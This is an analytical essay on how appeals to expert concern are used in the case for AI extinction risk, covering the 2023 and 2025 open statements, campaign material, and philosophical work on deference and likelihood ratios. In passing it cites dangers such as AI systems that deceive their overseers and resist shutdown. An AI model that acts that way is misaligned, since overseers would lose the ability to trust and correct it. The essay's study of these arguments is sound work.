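# Appeals to expert concern in the case for AI extinction risk

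## What an appeal to expert concern is

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several dangers: the use of AI to design biological weapons, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can contain it. Researchers often express their worry as a p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Figures of 10 or 20 per cent are common among prominent researchers. Such figures have also reached a very large public since September 2026, when a resignation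 post by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic drew more than 110 million views.

Most of that public cannot assess the reasoning behind the numbers. A novice is someone in this position, who cannot judge the experts' reasons directly and must judge the experts instead. A novice can still defer to an expert, which means moving their own belief towards the expert's because the expert holds it. Some short cases for taking extinction risk seriously rely on deference. They report that leading researchers and the heads of AI laboratories believe the danger is real, without explaining how the catastrophe would happen. An appeal to expert concern is an argument of this kind, that AI extinction risk is serious because qualified people say so.

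### An argument beside a signature

An object-level argument is an argument about the thing itself, here how and why advanced AI could cause extinction. The blogger Linch, in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, gives a compact one, which runs roughly like this:

1. The largest technology companies are building systems that will outdo humans at almost every task of economic or military importance.
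2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the world, and will do more than match patterns.
3. Developers cannot specify what such a system will want or verify what it will do. They can only train it and hope the training holds.
4. So this could end very badly.

A sceptic can dispute any of the four lines. They might doubt that the systems will have goals in any strong sense, or grant the first three lines and ask why "very badly" should mean extinction, which the four lines leave open.

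By contrast, the *Statement on AI Risk*, released by the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence, according to which reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a worldwide priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories are giving testimony, which is someone's statement that something is so, offered as a reason to believe it. The statement gives no argument whose steps a doubter could dispute, so a doubter can only ask who signed it, what they know and whether they mean it.

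AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, expressly leaves evidence from opinion out of its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. It files expert opinion elsewhere in its wiki, under "general evidence", a heading for considerations that don't point to a specific scenario.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the 2023 sentence when it came out, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared that award and led AI research at Meta, did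 not sign. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories also included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Others came from well outside the field, including Bill Gates, a US congressman and a professor of climate science. The centre lists signatories as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and places Altman in the second group.

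The sentence gives no mechanism, probability, date or policy. The Irish Times, in *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023), pointed out that the signatories had not even made clear what might become extinct. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he deliberately kept the text to 22 words to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He said that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. Leaving out the mechanism made the long list of names possible, because people who disagreed about how AI might kill everyone could sign the same statement. Their signatures jointly support only what that statement says.

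On the statement's own page, the Center for AI Safety gives a fairly modest purpose. It says that experts find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to overcome this obstacle and "open up discussion". The statement is also meant to create common knowledge, so that people know many experts are worried and know that others know it too. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The centre also offered an argument to accompany the signatures. *AI Safety Newsletter #11* asked why exactly AI is such a risk and referred readers to a new paper from the centre for the answer.

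The centre's press release went further than the sentence people had signed. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and it described the coalition of signatories as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. The signed sentence only lists reducing AI risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person can agree with it while thinking AI is by far the least likely of the three to end in disaster.

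The second statement came on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in March 2023 had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates among the early signatories, and a campaigners' *Cheat sheet* from April 2026 puts the total number of signatories above 136,000.

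This text is weaker testimony about extinction than its predecessor. The word "extinction" appears only in the preamble, where it comes last, after economic obsolescence, lost liberties and national security. A person could therefore sign because they worried about jobs and still think extinction far-fetched.

The 2025 text also uses expert opinion differently. The 2023 signatories offer their own judgement as a reason for concern, while the 2025 text calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It leaves open whose agreement would count, how broad that agreement would have to be and who would certify it. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to this "until proven safe" element in particular, because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who sets out the dispute in *New Statement Calls For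 Not Building Superintelligence*, answers that the text is meant to create common knowledge, not to serve as a detailed policy.

Signing the 22-word statement of May 2023 doesn't show what a signer would be willing to give up. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, on AISafety.info, a website that specialists and volunteers run to explain AI risk, describes the statement alongside other letters. The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop some of their work, and Elon Musk was the only one of their leaders to sign. The May 2023 statement asked for no restrictions, and the heads of most leading companies signed. The 2025 statement demanded a prohibition, and no AI company leader had signed it as of October 2025. The demand for restrictions may not be the only reason for this pattern, because the texts also differ in other ways.

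### Three uses of the same names

A writer may cite concerned experts in one of three ways: to support an argument already stated, to show that the question deserves attention before making the argument, or as a substitute for an argument about the risk itself. A rough test is to remove the experts and see what remains. The first use leaves the argument, the second leaves a question and usually some direction towards an answer, and the third leaves only a conclusion, often with a policy proposal.

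AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* clearly uses expert concern as support. It argues that developers train systems whose workings they do not understand, and that such systems may learn goals other than the intended ones. It also argues that almost any goal would lead a sufficiently capable system to seek control and resources, and that a system that had taken control might remove humans as opponents or crowd them out as competitors. A heading about scientists sounding the alarm, with Hinton, Bengio and Altman under it, appears only after this argument. Removing that section would make the argument neither stronger nor weaker.

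*Experts are highly concerned*, the twelfth article in a series on the same site, AISafety.info, is devoted entirely to the experts. It explains that because its own case is non-technical, readers may wonder whether people who know the technical details find the concerns legitimate. If those people did not, readers might dismiss the topic as science fiction and stop thinking about it. The article comes close to saying outright that it cites experts to get the topic a hearing.

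What follows is mostly quotations, first from people who build AI and then from academics "who are not selling anything". The numbers do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, whereas Musk's 10 to 20 per cent was his reply to a question about killer robots annihilating humanity. Hinton puts the risk above 50 per cent on his own reasoning but lowers it to between 10 and 20 per cent because others disagree, so the figure people usually quote from him already includes his deference to other experts. The writers acknowledge that LeCun and Andrew Ng, another leading AI scientist, dismiss the risk. They say almost nothing about how the disaster would happen, and the closest they come is quoting a remark by Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's main textbook, about losing control of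 our own civilisation.

This is not a defect within the series, because the other articles make the argument. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* shows the intended order. It makes three claims about AI first and mentions the worried experts only in the fourth. But someone who is sent only this page in a chat gets expert concern as a substitute for the argument, even if the writers didn't intend that.

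The 2023 statement has been used in the same two ways. Except in their press release, its makers presented it as a request that the concern be heard. The same day, the Future of Life Institute published *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), which cited the "who's who" of endorsers to show that the view was now mainstream, then immediately made recommendations modelled on the treaties against nuclear and biological weapons.

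The clearest examples of expert concern used in place of an argument come from ControlAI, a campaign group. ControlAI (2026) reports that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers by March of that year. Its *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 British parliamentarians support, is four sentences long. In successive sentences, ControlAI cites warnings of extinction from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives, praises specialised AI, asserts without argument that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and requests binding regulation. The version for the public, ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, goes straight from the warnings to the demand.

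ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* is a more mixed example. Its section on what the experts are warning about contains the 22 words again and six portraits of signatories. Further down, it gives some reasoning. One line attributes the danger to AI more powerful than any company or nation, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in a testimonial that nobody can predict entities more intelligent than ourselves. Still, the page relies almost entirely on the names. According to its headline, the experts call the risk "on par with nuclear war", the same overstatement as in the 2023 press release.

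The 2025 statement is harder to classify. When used to support prohibition, it offers expert concern in place of argument, because the preamble lists worries without giving arguments for them. It is barely an appeal to expert concern when used to show that extinction is a live danger, since its signatories do not assert that it is.

### Why the argument so often drops out

Russell has written a book on the problem of controlling AI and could speak on his own authority. But in his three-sentence comment for the Future of Life Institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he attributes the crucial claim, that superintelligence has a real chance of wiping out humanity, to "its developers".

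*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the pressures García Martínez faced when she briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A briefing lasted 45 minutes. Such listeners need a lot of background before they hear an argument about machines that scheme against their developers, and she warns that without it, talk of AI escaping containment sounds abrupt.

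She compares two ways to open a meeting with a lawmaker. If she starts by claiming that AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker will probably ask "How so?", and she then has to defend the claim, though by her own account she lacks the authority to do so. If she starts with the 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories, the lawmaker reads down the page and sometimes remarks, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." (Gates is one of the "Other Notable Figures".) She then turns to what is driving the concern and begins to explain how developers make these systems. ControlAI's four printed sentences give the names without the argument, but in a 45-minute meeting she has time for both and uses the names to get the argument heard.

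Newcomers tend to ask whether people seriously worry about existential risk from AI before they ask how AI could cause a catastrophe. AISafety.info's *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* takes its title from the first question, and a list of names is the right answer to it. The list becomes a substitute for an explanation when someone repeats it as an answer to the second.

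Experts' names are also easy to remember and repeat. García Martínez notes that politicians must be able to explain a position in their own words, and that they soon forget a dense argument. The campaigners' *Cheat sheet* for meetings with legislators lists, under "key stats to drop", the number of people who signed the 2023 statement and Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent.

Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation, however. In The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, the reporter mentions that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, then gives the reason in one sentence: if they built something smarter than us, how would they keep it on our side? That is only the beginning of an argument, but a listener can already disagree with it.

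## The argument, premise by premise

AI Impacts has sometimes included expert opinion in its list of arguments. In a version from August 2024, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart list it as the last of ten arguments and give it two premises. The first is that the people best placed to judge existential risk from AI are AI researchers, forecasting experts, specialists in AI risk, some social scientists and a few others. The second is that the median members of these groups often put "substantial credence", for example 5 per cent, on AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment. Several other arguments on the list end with a "therefore", but this one has no conclusion, so readers have to guess what the premises are meant to prove.

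The premise about medians is loose, because a median is only the middle answer, and a group with a median of 5 per cent may contain many people who think the risk is close to zero. Calling the risk "substantial" is also a judgement that 5 per cent is a lot for an outcome this bad. The example figure also changed. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a blog snapshot of the same list from two days earlier, gives "0.4% to 5%". The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, so a reader who wants a number from the argument has to know which group of experts it comes from.

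### The missing premise

A layperson can accept both premises without changing their own view. They might agree that researchers and forecasters are better placed than anyone else to judge the risk, but think that even these people are guessing. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, makes roughly this argument. Its author would trust a physician over an eight-year-old to read an MRI scan. But the author suggests that you may want to give the two equal weight on a coming apocalypse, because forecasts that reach beyond the next decade and depend on several assumptions concern things that nobody can know.

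To get any further, the argument needs a bridge premise that connects what the experts think to what a layperson should think. With that premise added, it runs:

1. AI researchers, forecasting experts, specialists in AI risk and some others are better placed than anyone else to judge the existential risk from AI.
2. The median members of these groups often put a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent, on AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment.
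3. A layperson should move their own belief towards the view of the people best placed to judge.
4. So a layperson should move their own probability of such a catastrophe towards a substantial figure.

This gap is familiar in the study of argument. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) gives the usual form of an argument from expert opinion: a source is an expert in some domain, the source asserts a claim within that domain, and so the claim is true. A fuller version, which Walton wrote with Chris Reed, adds the premise that if such an expert asserts the claim, then it is true. That premise has exceptions, and Walton treats it as defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but gives way when someone finds a reason against it in a particular case. Step 3 is plausible only if read the same way.

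Step 3 also applies as much to the very worried as to the complacent. A reader who thinks catastrophe is almost certain should lower their estimate, much as Hinton does with his own. Campaigners have little reason to use the argument this way.

The phrase "best placed" is a weak point because it ranks people without saying how well placed any of them is. Mizrahi (2019), a philosopher who doubts that appeals to experts are strong arguments, insists on distinguishing them from arguments that rely on someone being in a position to know. A resident can direct a visitor to the station without being an expert in anything, and an employee who has used an unreleased AI model is in a position to know what it can do. Nobody is in a position to know what future systems will do to humanity, so steps 1 and 3 have to rely on expertise.

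Some people reject step 3 on principle. In the comments on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's essay on the same forum, one critic wrote that he was open to hearing smart people's arguments but would judge the arguments and not the people. Another commenter replied that this is a mistake for anyone who wants accurate beliefs, because you may have misjudged an expert's argument and should leave some room for the possibility that the expert is right. You can question an expert, disagree with them overall and still move part of the way towards their view. This is a good answer to someone who never defers, but it is less useful against the sceptic with the eight-year-old, who denies that anyone is credible on this question.

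### Three conclusions

According to step 4, a layperson should move some distance towards a figure. People who cite worried experts usually want to show something more definite, such as that the worry is not foolish and deserves investigation, that the probability is about the figure the experts give, or that a particular policy, such as a halt to the development of superintelligence, is warranted.

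The case for investigation needs the weakest premises. It requires only that the layperson no longer feel sure the risk is negligible, even if the 5 per cent figure is inaccurate, and a principle such as the one in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, that we should not neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or disempowerment. The essay counts a risk as credible if there is even a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, we develop technology we can't be confident of surviving. It argues mainly from what superintelligence could do. Its author appeals to expert opinion only when defending the essay in the comments, where he says that superintelligence is likelier within a decade when a fair number of experts take it seriously. He leaves the form of the response open because he is writing for people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

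Even this modest conclusion can be wrong. The same critic objected that large companies, universities and some governments already work on AI risk, and that nobody can research the safety of a technology that does not exist. If "deserves investigation" means more investigation than is happening now, the argument also needs the premises that present efforts fall short and that further work would find something out. The second objection is weaker, because researchers can study existing systems, though they would also have to establish how far the results apply to later ones.

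A layperson who starts with a much lower estimate has to defer to the experts almost completely to reach "about 5 per cent", rather than just move towards their figure. Suppose the layperson starts at 0.1 per cent and takes a weighted average of that and the experts' 5 per cent. If the experts get half the weight, the result is about 2.5 per cent. If they get a tenth, it is about 0.6 per cent.

Such complete deference makes sense only if the experts' numbers are accurate, so that roughly one in twenty of the risks they rate at 5 per cent would come about. The one counterargument that AI Impacts lists is that most of the groups have not demonstrated skill at forecasting and, as far as AI Impacts knows, none has done so for speculative events more than five years away. Later events may not settle whether the numbers were accurate either. As another commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants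 caution and research* pointed out, someone who gives superintelligence a 2 per cent chance of arriving within ten years can still think they were right when the ten years pass without it. Complete deference also requires a single figure to defer to, and the highest figure in the blog snapshot is more than twelve times the lowest.

A reader complained to AI Impacts that the list of ten arguments did not distinguish "existential risk is possible" from "existential risk is likely". The reader had assumed the question was whether it was likely and so often answered no, although an argument that includes a figure of 5 per cent is clearly not an argument that catastrophe is likely. The reader wrote that a credible but unlikely threat is worth working hard on, while a near certainty would call for drastic measures soon.

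An argument for drastic measures needs premises about the measures themselves. Even if the probability is 5 per cent, a halt could be a bad idea if states could not enforce it, if it moved the work to less careful developers, or if a less drastic step removed as much of the risk. These are questions about treaties, industry and policing, and a machine-learning researcher may know no more about them than anyone else.

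The case for a halt also needs a premise about values. With about eight billion people alive, a halt that cut the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to 4 would save 80 million lives in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes. Someone still has to decide whether removing one chance in a hundred of losing everyone is worth as much as saving 80 million people for certain, whether people who would otherwise never be born count, and how much delay to useful technology is acceptable. Two people could agree on every fact, and on the experts' probabilities, and still disagree about these questions. ControlAI's four-sentence campaign statement does not address them.

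### The charge of appealing to authority

Sceptics sometimes dismiss the whole argument as an "appeal to authority", a label that goes back to John Locke. *Whately on Arguments Involving Authority* (Hansen, 2006) recounts how Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1690, listed four sorts of argument people use to win agreement or at least "silence their opposition". One is to cite men whose learning, eminence or power has made their name, so that disagreeing seems immodest, even insolent. Locke called this the *argumentum ad verecundiam*, the argument to modesty. He objected that a person who stays silent out of respect for a great man has not shown that the great man is right. He contrasted it with arguing from the foundations of knowledge or probability, the only one of the four that he thought brings real instruction. In the AI case, that would be the object-level argument.

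Locke was therefore describing the listener's embarrassment at least as much as the speaker's evidence. ICAR's *Modesty*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, goes further, defining *ad verecundiam* as the response to an appeal to authority, in which you defer to someone you consider your superior, rather than the appeal itself.

Hansen reports that Jean Goodwin distinguishes kinds of authority by what happens to people who ignore them. Ignoring a commander brings punishment. Ignoring an expert is imprudent and turns out badly. Ignoring a person of great dignity is impudent and brings shame. She thinks Locke had the third kind in mind.

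Her distinction is useful for arguments about AI. Asking "Who are you to argue with Geoffrey Hinton?" threatens the doubter with shame, so Locke's complaint fully applies. Saying "Hinton has worked on these systems for decades, and you may regret ignoring him" appeals to his expertise, so the complaint doesn't apply. A long list of eminent signatories can both shame doubters and appeal to expertise. Official power can also be confused with expertise. Hansen, drawing on Walton, notes that it is a fallacy to accept a claim because of someone's official power, even if that person is also an expert. A chief executive's position lets them slow down their company's research, but it doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

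Modern textbooks often use Locke's Latin name for a different mistake, citing someone as an authority outside their field. Lander University's *Ad Verecundiam (Argument from Authority) Explained with Examples* gives the example of Linus Pauling, who held that his daily vitamin C had delayed his cancer by twenty years. His Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace did not make him an expert on preventing disease.

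Walton thinks it was too harsh to treat all appeals to expert opinion as fallacies, as was once common, because people cannot avoid relying on doctors and scientists. He still considers the reasoning dangerous, because listeners tend to give experts too much credit and feel presumptuous when they question them, and many everyday appeals don't even name the expert. He also reports a much harsher view from Mizrahi, who in 2013 cited evidence that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance and concluded that it is fallacious to argue that something is true because an expert says so. Walton answers that listeners should question the argument instead of just deciding whether to trust the expert. But if the experts in a field really do little better than chance, questions about their honesty or credentials will not make the argument sound.

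### Walton's six questions

Walton supplies six critical questions for testing an appeal to expert opinion. Most of the disputes over AI testimony fall under one of them.

| Question | What Walton asks | What it asks of the AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is the source as an expert? | How much does a distinguished record in building AI add to someone's credibility about catastrophe? |
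| Field | Is the source an expert in the field the claim belongs to? | Does extinction risk belong to machine learning, forecasting, security, some mixture of these, or no existing field? |
| Opinion | What did the source say that implies the claim? | Did the expert give a probability of extinction or of something wider, or only agree that the risk should be a priority? |
| Trustworthiness | Is the source personally reliable? | Do company heads, campaigners or researchers gain from calling AI dangerous, and do they mean it? |
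| Consistency | Does the claim agree with what other experts say? | How many comparable experts dismiss the risk, and how far apart are the estimates? |
| Backup evidence | Does the source have evidence for the claim? | What could count as evidence for an event that has never happened, and can the expert produce it? |

Walton places the burden of proof differently depending on the question. In the computer model of argument he uses, a sceptic who doubts an expert's trustworthiness, or says that other experts disagree, has to support the point before it defeats the argument. A sceptic who remarks that AI companies might profit from frightening people therefore also needs some sign that this motive is shaping what the companies say. But if the sceptic merely asks whether evidence backs the expert's claim, the appeal fails unless its defender can point to some.

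Under Walton's rules, if a listener asks what the experts' worry is based on, the person citing them has to explain at least some of that basis. This makes it awkward to offer expert concern as a substitute for arguing directly that AI poses an extinction risk.

### Refuting a reassurance

Katja Grace, who leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of surveys of published AI researchers, defends expert testimony in a way that relies much less on the experts' ability to forecast. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, she responds to critics who say that researchers have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. She concedes that the researchers' guesses are probably not a reliable forecast, but argues that they are still worth hearing because people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that were true,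 the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. But it isn't true, because the median estimate of that risk in her 2023 survey was at least 5 per cent.

The reassurance she describes was easy to find a decade ago. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) noted that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had expressed alarm about AI, but that none of them was an AI researcher, as far as the writer knew. It then cited AI researchers, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who said that the dystopian vision wrongly equates intelligence with autonomy. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of prestigious professors and industry scientists who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers.

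In 2016 Etzioni published a survey of his own, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Of the 80 respondents AI Impacts records, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. These answers don't support the headline, because they are about dates, and a person who thinks superintelligence is 30 years away can also think it will be extremely dangerous. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, added that Etzioni had not addressed the explanation of the danger in *Superintelligence*, the book he was criticising, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Stuart Russell later titled an article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which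 still put experts on the reassuring side.

The reassurance was itself an appeal to expert opinion, on the reasoning that nobody else need worry because the people who would know aren't worried. To refute it, Grace only has to show that many researchers honestly report some concern, not that they forecast well. This is a problem for a sceptic such as the one who gave the physician example, because if researchers' opinions about the distant future are worthless, their supposed calm was worthless too, and confidence that AI is safe needs another basis.

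The stronger the reassurance, the less evidence it takes to refute it. One worried researcher disproves the claim that no researchers are worried. The claim that only a few cranks are worried is more reasonable, and a list of names cannot disprove it, because in a large field one can compile a long list of people who hold almost any opinion. Disproving it takes a reasonably representative survey.

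This defence is still limited, because removing a reason for calm does not by itself give a reason for concern. Grace also needs the premise that a severe risk deserves a serious look if informed people are unsure about it. Most people would accept that premise. But losing the reassurance would not affect someone who dismissed the risk for other reasons, perhaps because they think superintelligence is impossible.

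The defence also does not establish how large the risk is. "Nobody in AI is worried" would be false whether the typical researcher put the risk at 0.5 per cent or 50 per cent. Grace does not claim otherwise. She sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and treats them as rough estimates.

She has another argument that goes somewhat further. Policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future. A government that rushes a technology has guessed at its harms just as much as one that regulates it. Where no trustworthy quantitative model exists, she argues, the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is deciding. This gives officials some reason to use the researchers' figure instead of their own guesses. But the argument works only if researchers are better informed about this question than officials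 are, which is step 1 of the repaired argument. If they know no more than officials do, surveying thousands of them doesn't make their figure a better guide.

Advocates of a halt can use this argument against officials who want to wait until the experts are certain, because waiting is also a decision made under uncertainty. But the argument applies equally to every policy, so it gives no reason to choose a halt over licensing or carrying on as before. Grace advises that urgent and more dedicated analysis is often a better response to the surveys than acting on the exact numbers.

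## When it is reasonable to defer to experts

The repaired argument assumes that a layperson should move their belief towards the view of the people best placed to judge. People usually do this without noticing. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but gathering it for all of them would take more time and talent than he has.

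Hardwig, a philosopher, concludes that a person can have a good reason to believe something without evidence for it. Suppose Anna has investigated a question properly, and Ben has good reason to think so. Then Ben has good reason to believe what she found, even if he could never follow her reasoning and does not understand the conclusion. Anyone who denies this has to say that most beliefs in a complex society are irrational, and become more so as the society learns more. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

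He concludes from this that it is irrational to refuse to defer to a person you accept as an expert, because a layperson may raise objections but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good.

This argument is hard to apply to AI. Hardwig's experts are people who have studied a question at length, and he assumes that such study helps to settle it. The sceptic who compared a physician with an eight-year-old denies that it does so for questions about extinction. Hardwig also holds that a chain of people citing one another must end with someone who has the evidence. When Russell attributes the claim that superintelligence could wipe out humanity to "its developers", a novice needs to know what evidence the developers have seen, and whether they got the idea from Russell.

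Hardwig lets a layperson reject an expert who is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. When even the best experts disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do, he advises the layperson to suspend belief or admit that their belief has no rational basis. Someone who suspends belief about extinction can't also feel sure that we are safe, so they still have reason to take the warnings seriously, just as a walker who suspends belief about whether a mushroom is poisonous has reason not to eat it.

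A more radical critic would deny that experts have any special standing. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as everyone else, which undercuts one possible reason to trust them. This weakens the case for deference but does not remove it, because experts still have specialist knowledge. A radiologist still knows what a tumour looks like, even if she clings to a first impression as stubbornly as any patient.

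### A novice between rival experts

Hardwig thinks a layperson's trust in an expert is at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), also a philosopher, asks in *Experts* whether a novice can do better than blind trust without becoming an expert. He considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no usable opinion of their own. He compares this novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use in a similar way: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, the appraisals of people who rate experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

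Novices often can't judge experts' arguments directly, because much of what experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can check whether it is true. Some esoteric statements use technical words, but others are in plain English that a novice can understand and still not be able to assess. Linch's third step, that developers cannot specify what an AI system will want or verify what it will do, is an example of the second kind, because its truth depends on how well training and testing methods work.

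A novice who cannot tell whether the experts' arguments are sound can still watch how they argue. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and warns that it is delicate, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. An appeal to names alone doesn't give the novice even this evidence, because it doesn't show how the signatories would answer LeCun.

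The novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each side. A list of signatories gives a number for one side only. Goldman thinks that even when a novice has both numbers, it is often a mistake to go with the larger group, because its members may be less reliable or may have copied one another's views. For example, he would not advise a novice to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

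Academic degrees and professional qualifications record the ratings of "meta-experts", people who rate other experts. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among established figures that a newcomer has mastered the field's methods and accepted facts. This works less well when there is no established field. The Turing Award cannot help a novice choose between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, because they shared it, and it was not awarded for judging extinction risk. A future degree in AI risk might not help much either. Goldman cites a critique of the mental health professions, which have many credentials even though their real expertise is, scientifically, very much in doubt.

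An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The researchers may not have lied, because an interest can also distort a sincere opinion. In AI, interests can bias opinion in either direction, since an executive may gain from calling the product powerful and also from calling it safe. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. A novice who checks one expert's opinion against a colleague's will then meet the same bias.

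Alvin Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether they were right. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that novices don't, and novices can recognise this without learning it themselves. They can't check a prediction of human extinction this way, because nobody would survive to see it come true. They can only look at how well the experts predicted other things, such as the pace of AI progress, and hope that the skill carries over.

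All five tests are also hard to apply. Someone who knows nothing about AI may not notice that a rebuttal misses the point, or that an award is for the wrong kind of work.

### How far a warning should move a belief

These tests help a novice judge how informative a warning is. One measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

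Suppose a layperson thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that an expert is three times as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. In 10,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100 and not real in 9,900. If the expert warns in 60 per cent of the cases where it is real and 20 per cent of the cases where it is not, there will be 60 correct warnings and 1,980 false alarms. About 2.9 per cent of the warnings are correct, so a warning should raise the layperson's estimate from 1 per cent to about 2.9 per cent.

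If an expert's warning triples the odds, someone who started at 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99) would move to about 3 per cent (3 to 99), while someone who started at 10 per cent (1 to 9) would move to 25 per cent (3 to 9). Two people can therefore respond equally reasonably to the same expert and still hold very different estimates.

If an expert would have given a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change anyone's estimate, which is why an expert's motives matter. The same rule applies to reassurance. In the example, the expert stays calm in 40 per cent of the dangerous cases and 80 per cent of the safe ones, so staying calm halves the odds of danger. If a novice hears one such expert warn and a second, equally reliable and independent expert stay calm, the novice should put the probability of danger at about 1.5 per cent. Campaigners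 who count Hinton's warning as evidence also have to count LeCun's dismissal.

When there are more experts, the result depends heavily on whether they reached their views independently. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would multiply the odds by 59,049 (three to the tenth power). A layperson who started at 1 per cent would then be more than 99.8 per cent sure of the danger. If all ten warnings merely repeated one source, the odds would be multiplied by three only once, and the layperson would be at 2.9 per cent.

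Goldman gives the general rule for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim H. Writing P(X | H) for the probability that X believes H if H is true, their combined likelihood ratio is:

(P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)) × (P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H))

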